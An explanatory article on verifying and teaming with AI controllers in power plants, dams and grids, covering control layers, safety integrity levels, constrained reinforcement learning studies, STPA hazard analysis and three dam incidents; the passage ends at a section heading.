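# Verification and human-machine teaming for AI control of power plants, dams and other safety-critical infrastructure

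## How plants, dams and grids are controlled, and where AI enters

Power plants, dams and electricity grids are safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Their owners run them with operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Most moment-to-moment control is automatic. A small crew in a control room sets targets, watches displays and steps in when something looks wrong. If the plant crosses a limit, separate protection equipment is designed to bring it to a safe state.

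Engineers have begun adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this arrangement, mostly machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This raises the problem of verification, or how to show that such a component is safe before it can affect the equipment. It also raises a problem of teamwork, because operators have to work with the AI, including when it is wrong. Both problems depend on where the AI sits in the control system.

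### The layers of control

Sensors and actuators make up the lowest level of a control system. In a gas-fired plant, a thermocouple measures the steam temperature and a valve admits fuel. In a reactor, detectors count neutrons and motors move the control rods. A dam has a gauge for the reservoir level and hoists that lift the spillway gates. A grid has circuit breakers and meters for voltage and frequency. Technicians calibrate and repair this equipment, and can crank a gate by hand if they must. Not every sensor drives an actuator. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes monitoring systems in which the reading goes only to a person, who then works out what to do.

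In a feedback loop, a controller compares a sensor's measurement with a set point (the desired value), computes a correction, sends it to an actuator and repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. A steam plant uses such a loop to hold the water level in its boiler. At a dam, a small industrial computer beside the gate uses one to keep the gate at the commanded opening.

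The grid's fast loop is the governor, a speed control on each generating unit. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz). Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and the governor then raises output. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of those grids, gives a typical "droop" setting of 5 percent, meaning that a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 Hz, would call up a unit's full output. A fall of 0.06 Hz therefore adds 2 percent of capacity. This happens automatically, faster than an operator could act. In a fast loop, the operator chooses the set point, watches the trend, and switches the loop to manual when it does not work properly.

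Governors stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. Supervisory control, the layer that sets targets for the fast controllers beneath it, restores the frequency. Inside a power plant, a distributed control system sets these targets for the boiler, turbine and generator together. Dams and grids are spread over long distances, so they usually use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A server in a control centre polls remote field units every few seconds or every minute, displays the values, and sends back new set points. One operator might use SCADA to watch several dams on a river and order a gate moved from 20 to 40 percent open.

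For a grid the supervisory calculation is simple enough to show. Each balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply to demand in one area, computes an area control error (ACE). Leaving out a small correction for faulty meters:

ACE = (actual flow out − scheduled flow out) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Flows are in megawatts (MW). B, a negative number, represents the help that the area must give the shared grid for each tenth of a hertz of frequency error. NERC gives the example of an area that has bought 300 MW and has a B of −50. If 310 MW is flowing in and the frequency is 60.01 Hz, ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, and the area should generate 5 MW more. Software recalculates ACE at least every six seconds and signals generators to raise or lower their output. The dispatcher watches ACE, makes further adjustments by hand, and has to know when the inputs are bad. A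 balancing rule published by WECC, the regional reliability body for the western grid, requires the software to flag missing or faulty data on the operator's display.

Dispatch is the layer above this and plans roughly ten minutes to several hours ahead. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) places economic dispatch at this layer. Economic dispatch means choosing which units should run, and at what output, to meet demand cheaply. A plant receives the result as a target output. For a dam, the equivalent is the release plan, which balances storing water for power against leaving space for the next flood. People make more of the decisions at this layer than at any below it, with help from forecasts and optimisation software.

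The protection system is separate from the whole control chain, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST describes such systems as often fully independent, so that a fault in ordinary control cannot disable them, though some newer products let the two communicate. In the reactor design that EDF Energy documents, the protection system drops the control rods to stop the chain reaction and helps keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material confined. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists the control system and the trip system as separate "echelons of defense". On a grid, relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second when frequency falls too far. A dam may have an independent high-water switch, and many dams have an ungated spillway that needs no control.

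Operators can trip a plant by hand, and after an automatic trip they follow procedures to keep it stable. Some new designs require less work from operators. GE Vernova claims that its BWRX-300 reactor needs no active monitoring of critical safety functions to support near-term operator action in design-basis events, the accidents that designers must plan for. Protection equipment is expensive. The National Academies' *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reported that safety-grade nuclear equipment can cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent, most of which would not meet the requirements.

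### Advisory mode and closed loop

AI can be used at any of these layers, in either advisory or closed-loop mode. In advisory mode, the software proposes an action and a human operator carries it out or declines. In closed-loop mode, the software's output moves the equipment without a human step in between. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any feedback loop.) The table gives examples of each mode.

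| Layer | Advisory mode | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Alerts a technician to a drifting level gauge | Supplies an estimated level that the controller uses in place of the gauge |
| Fast feedback loops | Proposes new tuning for a boiler controller | Positions the fuel valve directly |
| Supervisory control | Displays a proposed gate opening | Sends the gate opening to the field unit |
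| Dispatch | Drafts a release plan or generating schedule | Issues the schedule to the plants |
| Protection system | Warns the crew that a limit is near | Trips the reactor, or fails to |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, lists uses of AI that mostly fall in the first column. These models search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance or support an operator's decision. Some local controllers also run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing or holding a known safe state. The list mixes established and potential uses and gives no installation counts, so it is a poor guide to how common these uses are. A few operators have put learned controllers in closed loop.

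CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". It also advises them to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. According to the same guidance, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

An AI component's position matters because the same error does different damage in different places. Suppose a learned estimator reports the grid frequency 0.05 Hz too high. If its output goes only to a dispatcher's screen, the dispatcher may notice that another meter shows a different value and call for a repair. If the output goes into the ACE calculation in NERC's example, the error adds 10 × 50 × 0.05 = 25 MW to the result. The software then cuts 25 MW of generation that the area needed and doesn't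 restore it until someone finds the fault.

In a governor with 5 percent droop, the error cuts a unit's output by about 1.7 percent within seconds (ignoring the small dead band in which governors do not respond). A 600 MW unit would lose about 10 MW, and other units would make up the loss. But if a vendor has installed the same model on every unit, they all cut back together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the NRC includes it in its training text on distributed control systems.

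Dangerous faults in a protection system usually stay hidden until the plant needs protecting. For example, an error that makes a load-shedding relay act late may have no effect for years, because frequency rarely comes near the threshold. Then, when a large generator fails, the relay disconnects customers too late. An error in the other direction would disconnect customers unnecessarily, which is disruptive but visible.

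So advisory mode provides time and a second opinion only if the operator has independent information and a few minutes to use it.

### What "safe" means to an engineer

Safety engineers judge such errors in terms of harm, hazard and risk. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a reservoir about to overtop an earthen dam. Risk combines how often the harm would occur with how severe it would be. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and calls a system safe when its risk is below that level. By this definition nothing is absolutely safe, and the tolerable level can change. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted risks that no airline passenger would.

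Someone still has to set the threshold, and the law sometimes partly determines it. English law requires owners to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". According to Ladkin (2008), the British safety regulator uses IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, to judge whether they have done so.

Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements, while validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real use. For example, a spillway gate may be required to open fully within ten minutes of a command. An engineer can verify this by timing the gate. Validation checks whether ten minutes is fast enough for the floods on that river, which it may not be even if the gate meets the requirement.

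The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists the hazards, the safeguard against each, and the reasons for judging the remaining risk tolerable. The stated use matters because, as the National Academies point out, the argument holds only while the system runs in conditions like those its designers considered.

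IEC 61508 turns tolerable risk into a number that an equipment designer can work to. Its second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), replaced the first of 1998. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level sets an upper limit on how often the function may fail dangerously. O'Sullivan's *Safety integrity levels* gives one set of bands for functions that work continuously and another for functions that wait for a rare demand, such as an emergency shutdown. The years in the table were converted from the hourly rates.

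| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous mode | Average years between dangerous failures | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1e-6 to 1e-5 | 11 to 114 | 1e-2 to 1e-1 |
| SIL 2 | 1e-7 to 1e-6 | 114 to 1,140 | 1e-3 to 1e-2 |
| SIL 3 | 1e-8 to 1e-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 | 1e-4 to 1e-3 |
| SIL 4 | 1e-9 to 1e-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 | 1e-5 to 1e-4 |

The required level depends on how far the risk without the safety function exceeds the tolerable risk. If a boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once in ten years, and the owner can tolerate one rupture in 50,000 years, the shutdown function has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000. It can therefore fail on at most one demand in 5,000, a probability of 2e-4, which falls in the SIL 3 band. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design.

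The National Academies compare these figures with the error rate of image classifiers, where 5 percent on a standard benchmark counts as excellent, and conclude that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is loose, because errors per image and dangerous failures per hour are different quantities, and most errors endanger nobody. But the gap is still large after converting one into the other. At one decision a minute, a 5 percent error rate produces three errors an hour. To reach even the lenient end of SIL 1, the rest of the system would have to make all but about one in 300,000 of those errors harmless.

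### Why a neural network fits badly into the V-model

Developers of safety-critical software usually follow the V-model. They work down the left arm of the V by breaking the requirements for the whole system into requirements for subsystems and then for modules, and finally write the code. They work up the right arm by testing the modules, then the subsystems, then the complete system, each against the requirements at the same level on the left. The model depends on traceability, which means that a reviewer should be able to trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and any line of code to the reason for it.

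This works for an ordinary gate program, where the reviewer can find the line that opens the gate when the water exceeds its limit. A neural network has no such line. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions with numerical parameters, often thousands or millions of them, that a training algorithm adjusts step by step to reduce the errors on a set of examples. The code that runs the network is short and much the same whether the network controls a gate or labels photographs. Whatever makes it open the gate at high water is spread across the parameters, and changing any one of them can alter the output in situations unrelated to high water. The National Academies say that such techniques are not "specification driven", and that much of what engineers know about preventing systematic faults in software therefore does not carry over.

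The training examples serve as an inadequate specification. Low error on them does not guarantee low error on new inputs. The output is untrustworthy for inputs outside the range of the examples, and existing methods have difficulty detecting such inputs. Testing, on the right arm of the V, is also weaker. Testers of ordinary software can measure what share of its branches their tests have exercised. A typical neural network has few or no branches, so a handful of tests can run every line of its code and leave almost all of its behaviour unexamined.

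The misfit is worst at the bottom of the V. At the top, an owner can still write a requirement about the reservoir level or the grid frequency and test the whole system against it, regardless of what the system contains. Coverage is also less of a problem for many plant controllers than for the cameras and radars that the National Academies mostly consider, because a controller may take a dozen numbers as input, while a camera supplies millions of pixels. But the training data for either kind of system does not include a flood larger than any on record.

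## Training AI controllers and using them in real plants

A learned controller is a control rule, usually a neural network, trained on data or in a simulator. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Because the program can't be allowed to learn by trial and error on a working power station, developers train it in a simulator or on the plant's past records. How well the controller then works in the plant depends largely on how closely the simulator or records match it.

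### Putting a price on broken limits

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the controller receives the state, which for a dam might be the reservoir level, the inflow and a rain forecast. It chooses an action, such as how much water to release, and then receives a reward, a number such as the value of the electricity generated. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise R(π), the expected total reward. The total usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

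A controller trained only on electricity sales would tend to keep the reservoir nearly full, since each cubic metre yields more energy when it falls further. That would leave little room for a flood. So designers add a cost, say 1 for every hour that the water stands above a limit, and pose the problem as:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l

C(π) is the expected total cost and l is the most that the designer will accept. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process.

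One way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and to alternate between two steps. The first step holds λ fixed and improves the policy's score on R(π) − λ(C(π) − l). The second compares the policy's cost with the limit and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − l))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Suppose the limit is one hour above the mark per year, the current policy averages three, and η is 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.2, and in the next round each hour above the mark lowers the score by more. Once the average drops below one hour, λ falls again, though never below zero.

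This method limits an average, which is much weaker than keeping the water below the mark at every moment. A controller that stays below the mark for 99 years and then spends 100 hours above it in a single flood in the hundredth year averages one hour per year, so it meets the limit even though the dam may not survive. A cost of 1 per hour also treats a centimetre of excess water the same as a metre. Training can only estimate C(π) from the floods in the simulator or the records, so if those floods are too mild, the estimate will be too low.

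### Load changes at a simulated reactor

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tried to move from a limit on the average to a limit on the chance of any violation. They used a design for a 320 MW reactor cooled by molten salt. The learned controller's task is load-following, which means changing the reactor's output as the grid's demand changes. It sets the power target from the supervisory layer, and three conventional feedback loops then adjust the reactor and two pumps. It must also respect two temperature limits in a second salt circuit that the loops do not control directly. The limits are meant to avoid wear, because repeated temperature swings can crack components.

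If each time step has a cost of 1 when the plant breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the average number of violating steps per run. Every run with a violation contains at least one such step, so the share of runs with a violation cannot exceed that average. If training keeps the average at or below 0.01, at least 99 percent of runs have no violations. With two limits, each held to an average of at most δ violating steps per run, the share of runs with no violations is at least 1 − 2δ. Sun and colleagues train against a stricter, discounted form of this condition.

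The controller trained on 21,600 simulated episodes, with one multiplier for each of the two temperature limits. Both multipliers started at zero and could only rise, which prevents training from swinging between safe and unsafe policies. Early in training, the controller followed demand even when this broke the limits. As the multipliers rose, it began to follow demand less closely when a temperature neared its limit.

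The final controller, which used a learned multiplier, broke a limit 0.15 percent of the time in 30 test episodes. Fixed multipliers did worse, with limits broken 37 percent of the time at a value of 0.1 and 0.33 percent of the time at the best value tested.

But each run has 2,250 steps, so 0.15 percent is an average of about 3.4 steps in violation per run. The argument above works only if that average is well below one, so here it can't show that any run was clean. The same average could come from a few bad runs among many clean ones, or from a brief violation in every run. The violations were at least very small in size.

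A larger problem appeared when Sun and colleagues moved the controller to Argonne's full physics simulator. They had trained it on a much simpler model fitted to that simulator's output, because the full simulator takes days to compute one load change and reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of interactions. In the full simulator, with a cap on how fast its power target could change, the controller followed demand well until the inlet temperature neared its limit. Then the power target began to oscillate, and other plant variables became unstable.

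Sun and colleagues suspect that the simple model was trained only on smooth load changes, and so did not capture how sharply reactor power responds to abrupt ones. They had added the constraint specifically to handle abrupt changes, but the controller failed during them.

### A language model that positions control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) took SmolLM2, a small language model with 360 million parameters, and trained it to write control-rod commands as strings of numbers. The model receives the reactor's current power and the target power. It outputs six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each of two banks (groups of rods that move together).

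The training examples came from KOMODO, an open-source reactor simulator. In the first stage, the model trained on only the six rod numbers and learned what a valid command looks like. In the second, it learned which commands go with which change in power. A model trained without the first stage came within 5 percent of the target in only 0.3 percent of runs. Lee and colleagues trained models on three amounts of data and tested each one on 2,000 new simulator runs.

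| Training scenarios | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% of runs | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues use "closed-loop" in an unusual sense for these runs. The model issues one command, the simulator computes everything that follows, and a script checks the final power. The model receives no readings during the run, so it could not react if a rod stuck halfway. Sun's controller receives new readings at every step and must stay within temperature limits. The language model's task is easier because it makes only one decision and has only a power target to reach, but harder because it cannot make corrections. The 92 percent and Sun's 0.15 percent measure different things, and neither shows which method would run a reactor better.

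With 100,000 scenarios, 53 of the 2,000 runs still missed the target by more than 5 percent. Nearly all of these came from the 75 runs in which the command moved both banks at once. Power changes below 10 percent were the hardest, with 86 percent of them landing within 5 percent of the target. One passage of the paper puts the worst error at under 2 percent, which contradicts the 53 misses above 5 percent. No run missed by more than 10 percent, but such misses could still occur in about one run in 670.

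For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested two simple formulas that turn the desired power change into one rod movement. The one with a single setting came within 5 percent in 40.7 percent of runs, and the one with six settings did so in 75.8 percent. They say that neither represents good modern practice, and they leave a comparison with stronger controllers to later work. The test therefore shows that the model learned something useful, but not that a plant would gain by replacing its present controls.

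The 92 percent success rate also depends on where the rods start, and the two banks started from the same positions in every run of the main test. When Lee and colleagues trained a version for two starting arrangements, it succeeded within 1 percent error 67.3 percent of the time from the original positions and 58.4 percent of the time from the mirrored ones. The largest error from the mirrored positions was 21.2 percent.

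The researchers also claim that the model worked out for itself which commands are reliable, because it moved only the second bank in 76 percent of runs, although such commands made up about 30 percent of its training examples. The evidence for this claim is mixed. When the starting positions were mirrored, the preference shifted towards the other bank, as the physics would suggest. But the model trained on 1,000 scenarios already used the second bank alone in 78 percent of runs while missing the 5 percent band in most of them, so knowledge of what works cannot fully explain the preference.

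The paper is careful about safety. Its results cover only one-step power changes under normal conditions in simulation, not faulty sensors, worn actuators or abnormal plant states, and the model does not output a confidence estimate for its commands. According to Lee and colleagues, the nuclear industry has so far used machine learning for diagnostics and document processing and kept it away from the controls. They do not propose to change that soon. In the near term, they favour a process in which an operator gets several candidate commands from the model, tries them in a simulator, checks them against procedures and approves one.

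### DeepThermal and the coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an advisory system of this kind, already in use in coal-fired power stations, was built. The system recommends settings for a boiler's fuel, air and steam controls so that the coal burns more completely. The researchers could not experiment on the boilers, and they considered an accurate physical simulator impossible to build because the process is too complex and parts of it are too hot to measure. Instead, they used one to two years of records from each plant, leaving out older data because the equipment had changed and aged.

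The records came from more than 800 sensors and covered about 100 control variables. Zhan and colleagues merged similar ones, which left 100 to 170 numbers to describe the state and 30 to 50 to describe the action, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds. The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and cutting nitrogen oxides at 0.2. There were separate penalties for missing the required load or leaving the allowed ranges of pressure and temperature.

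They added these costs together, with weights chosen by experts, and used a single multiplier as described above. Good pressure control can therefore offset poor temperature control, which separate multipliers, like those in the reactor study, would not allow.

They then trained a neural network on the records to act as the simulator. Its structure follows the plant's process, from the coal mills to the burner to the steam circuit. Training a controller against a learned simulator is dangerous because reinforcement learning will exploit the simulator's errors. Wherever the simulator wrongly predicts high efficiency, the controller will learn to steer the plant there, since a false reward raises its score as much as a real one. DeepThermal has two defences against this.

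The first is a filter for unstable predictions. The software adds small random changes to a simulated state and action, runs the simulator on each altered copy, and measures how much the predictions spread. If the spread is above a threshold, it discards the sample.

The second is a penalty for unfamiliar conditions. Another network estimates p, a measure of how common a given combination of state and action is in the plant's records. If p is below a threshold l_p, the software shrinks the reward:

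new reward = reward ÷ (1 + κ(l_p − p))

With κ set to 5, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The controller can still learn from unfamiliar conditions, but it gets less reward for entering them. Zhan and colleagues penalise such samples instead of removing them because operators tend to stick to the same habits, and a controller confined to those habits could hardly improve on them.

Both defences depend on thresholds that someone has to choose. In a standard benchmark of simulated walking and running robots, strict thresholds worked better on some datasets and loose ones on others. Neither defence proves that a prediction is correct, because a simulator's predictions can be consistent and still wrong.

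Four Chinese coal plants installed DeepThermal. The control room screen shows the current value of each control variable with the recommended value beneath it, coloured red if the gap between the two is large and yellow if it is medium. The operators made the adjustments themselves, so the system ran in advisory mode throughout. Zhan and colleagues designed it to be retrained every few months on new records to keep up with changes in the boiler as it ages.

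The main trials, at the Nanning power station, lasted 1 to 1.5 hours each. Efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at loads of 270, 290 and 310 MW. Three trials at the Langfang station in July 2020, one of them about two hours long, gave maximum gains of 0.51 to 0.65 points. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a half-percent efficiency gain at a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

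The trials are weak evidence for such a saving over a whole year. Each compares the same boiler before and after, without a control period in which the crew worked just as attentively but had no recommendations. The reported gain is the highest value reached minus the starting value, a difference that would usually be positive for any fluctuating quantity. Other measurements do support a real improvement. In one Langfang trial the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat was leaving through the chimney, and in another the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 percent.

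Zhan and colleagues report that all four plants ran safely. They tested the constraint itself on a simulated running robot by limiting the total torque at its joints. The torque stayed below the limit at all three settings they tried. The boiler trials provide weaker evidence about the constraint because every recommendation went through an experienced operator before any valve was adjusted.

### Closed loop on real equipment

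Learned controllers have run real equipment without an operator in between, mostly where a mistake does little harm. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists several cases in the cooling and ventilation of buildings. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind ran live experiments on commercial cooling systems at two sites, cutting energy use by about 9 percent at one and 13 percent at the other. Another learned controller took over heating and ventilation in a 15,000 square metre building in northern Europe in 2020. The review's example from power generation, DeepThermal, has operators between the controller and the equipment.

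Fusion research offers a faster and more demanding case. HL-3 is a Chinese tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In the experiments described in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024), a learned controller set the voltages of the magnet coils once every millisecond. It took control 1.6 seconds into the experiment, and a conventional controller resumed control after a fixed time. In a comparison run with constant voltages, the plasma's current and shape oscillated. This shows that the plasma needs feedback control, which the conventional controller also provides. The experiments do show that a neural network can run on a machine's own control computer at this speed. However, HL-3 produces no electricity, and the experiments did not test whether the learned controller could run continuously for months.

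The closest match to a working energy plant is a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a trial there in which a learned controller ran in closed loop. The network has two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity, a boiler, and a hot-water store that can take in heat when electricity prices favour running the units and release it later.

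The controller chose one of three settings for each of these four components every three minutes. It worked at the supervisory layer, so conventional controllers still ran the pumps and valves. It also had two restrictions that training could not remove. The software blocked any command to stop a heat-and-power unit that had run for less than three hours. If the temperature in the network's buffer tank left a fixed range (45 to 85 °C during production), the plant's ordinary rule-based control took over until it returned to that range.

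The researchers trained the controller in a physical simulation calibrated with plant data. In a two-day check, the simulation's energy totals were within 6 percent of the measured ones. They then compared the learned controller with the ordinary rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
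| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of a heat-and-power unit (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO2 (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18 percent, but with much more frequent starting and stopping. On the real network, it cost slightly more than the rule-based control, and the shortfall in water temperature tripled. The differences in cost and running time are too small to support a conclusion, since each real trial lasted only three days and the two began from different conditions. The larger temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. The plant remained stable, with the rule-based control as a backup.

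The controller also constantly switched the hot-water store between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat-and-power unit. This steadied the temperatures but made no use of changing electricity prices, which was a main reason for having the store. Lademann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the lack of price and demand forecasts among the inputs, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that gave too little value to the future. With a step of three minutes, a day has 480 steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the value of a saving one day ahead to less than 1 percent.

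A reservoir presents the same difficulty over a longer period. Its operator may hold back water in spring to generate electricity in summer. For a controller that decides every hour, three months is about 2,200 steps, and even a discount factor of 0.999 would count the summer's electricity at only 11 percent of its value. The designer can use longer steps or a factor closer to 1, but longer steps are poorly suited to a flood that arrives within hours. Because few large floods are on record, the controller has to learn about them from a simulator. In Darmstadt the researchers could measure their simulator's error by running the real network for three days, but a dam's owner cannot produce a large flood to check a simulator against.

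## Turning hazards into safety requirements that can be checked

Engineers can test whether a controller stays within a limit only after someone has written the limit down. A requirement like "operate the dam safely" is too vague to check a gate command against. Engineers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to numerical requirements for particular commands. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for doing this.

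### From a loss to a requirement

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with losses, which are deaths, damage or anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. In STPA, a hazard must be a system state that the designers can influence, so water above a dam's crest is a hazard but heavy rain is not. A sudden surge in the river below the dam is a hazard even when nobody is in the water, because the analyst assumes worst-case surroundings, in which somebody is.

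The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of which controller commands which equipment and what feedback it receives. Each controller has a process model, its stored information about the equipment, such as the water level it calculates from a gauge. An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst has to include that context when describing the action, because fully opening a gate may be right during a flood but deadly in dry weather.

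*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence pattern for turning each of the four kinds of unsafe control action into a constraint, meaning a requirement on the controller. The table applies the patterns to a spillway gate, with letters for the numbers an engineer still has to supply.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The gate stays shut while the reservoir fills to the crest | Shall open the gate when the level passes A |
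| Given wrongly | The gate opens too far while people are fishing below | Shall not raise the outflow faster than B |
| Wrong time or order | The gate starts to open long after the flood arrives | Shall start opening within C minutes of a rise in inflow |
| Wrong duration | The gate goes on opening after the outflow reaches its target | Shall stop opening within D seconds of reaching the target |

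Analysts list an unsafe action even when a backup exists to catch it, because the backup may fail when it is needed. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might issue the unsafe command, or the equipment might not carry out a safe one.

Accidents often happen without any component breaking. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody included them in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

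Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but this applies only to the ways a single command can be unsafe. The analyst can still miss some of the contexts that make a command unsafe, and finding them all is harder. Leveson and Thomas also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. That claim needs independent support, because Leveson created the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence.

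Once a constraint has a precise form, software can help check it. Abdulkhaleq's dissertation on STPA for software presents an algorithm that translates unsafe scenarios into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "at every moment, the level is below 100 metres". Engineers can then verify a program against these statements and generate test cases from them.

### Three dams

Real incidents show how a constraint can be missing, or present and useless. None of the three below involved AI.

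The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumped water to a hilltop reservoir and let it run back through turbines when the grid needed power. The reservoir had no spillway, so its safety depended on stopping the pumps before it overflowed. On 14 December 2005 the water went over the wall, the embankment gave way, and about 5.4 million cubic metres ran out in about 25 minutes. Nobody died, but the flood swept a park superintendent, his wife and their three children out of their home and injured them, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report says rebuilding reservoir a viable option*.

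*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports an investigation for FERC, the US regulator of hydropower. The water-level sensors hung in pipes that the owner, AmerenUE, had not anchored to the concrete because it did not want to pierce a new liner. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways, which lifted the sensors and made them read low. On the morning of the breach, an operator stopped the last pump when the display showed the water 1.0 metre below the lowest point of the wall. A day earlier, a pressure gauge in the power station had shown a level 1.3 metres higher than the sensors did.

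A separate backup had two probes near the top of the wall that would stop the pumps when wet. AmerenUE tested them successfully in 2004, then changed the logic so that both probes, instead of either one, had to be wet for 60 seconds. The investigators found the upper probe about 0.2 metres above the lowest point of the wall, so water would spill over before reaching it. They could not establish when or why someone had raised the probes, although one internal e-mail mentions avoiding false trips from waves. The probes and relays worked properly in later tests.

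In the terms introduced earlier, AmerenUE had verified the backup but not validated it. The missing constraint was that the backup must stop the pumps before the water reaches the lowest point of the wall. Staff knew that the sensors had moved, and in October they lowered the automatic stopping level by 0.6 metres. The new level was 0.9 metres below the lowest point, too small a margin for readings that were 1.3 metres low. According to FERC (2006), AmerenUE reported none of this to the regulator until after the breach.

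At Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, which holds drinking water, the failure went the other way. On 1 October 2020 the spillway gate opened without warning on people fishing in the river below. The flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second and the river from 1.8 to 4 metres, according to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*. The water swept at least five people downstream, and a father and son died. (North Shore News' *Metro Vancouver updates investigation of Cleveland Dam tragedy* gave a flow of more than 400, but the case study takes its figure from a river gauge, and the owner's staff reviewed it.)

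The dam was partway through a maintenance project at the time. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns the dam, conducted its own investigation and blamed human error in programming the gate's control system. Its finding does not identify the faulty instruction.

The danger was well known. Global News (2020) quotes a 2002 workplace-safety inspection that criticised a "recent and past history of inadvertent and uncontrolled operations of the spillway gate". After a release in June 2002, the owner added gauges, internal alarms, cameras, signs and lockout procedures for its workers. None of these would stop a gate already moving on a wrong instruction. The system lacked a limit on how fast the outflow may rise, enforced by something other than the program that moves the gate.

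The owner had also considered a public warning system but decided against it because of technical difficulties. It scheduled the first tests of interim public alarms for May 2021, according to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam updates* (2021), and added an emergency override to the gate.

The third case did no harm. On 7 April 2025, intruders took control of a small dam at Lake Risevatnet in western Norway and released about 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone stopped them, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). Norway's police security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers that August. *Hackers breach Norwegian dam, open valve at full capacity* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the flow barely exceeded the minimum the dam has to release.

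The valve worked as designed, but the intruders defeated the constraint that only the dam's operators may command it. The four-hour delay suggests that another constraint was missing or ineffective, namely that an alarm must sound within minutes whenever the valve's position differs from the one the operators ordered. Such an alarm does not depend on who sent the command, so it could also catch a faulty program.

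### A reservoir with two limits
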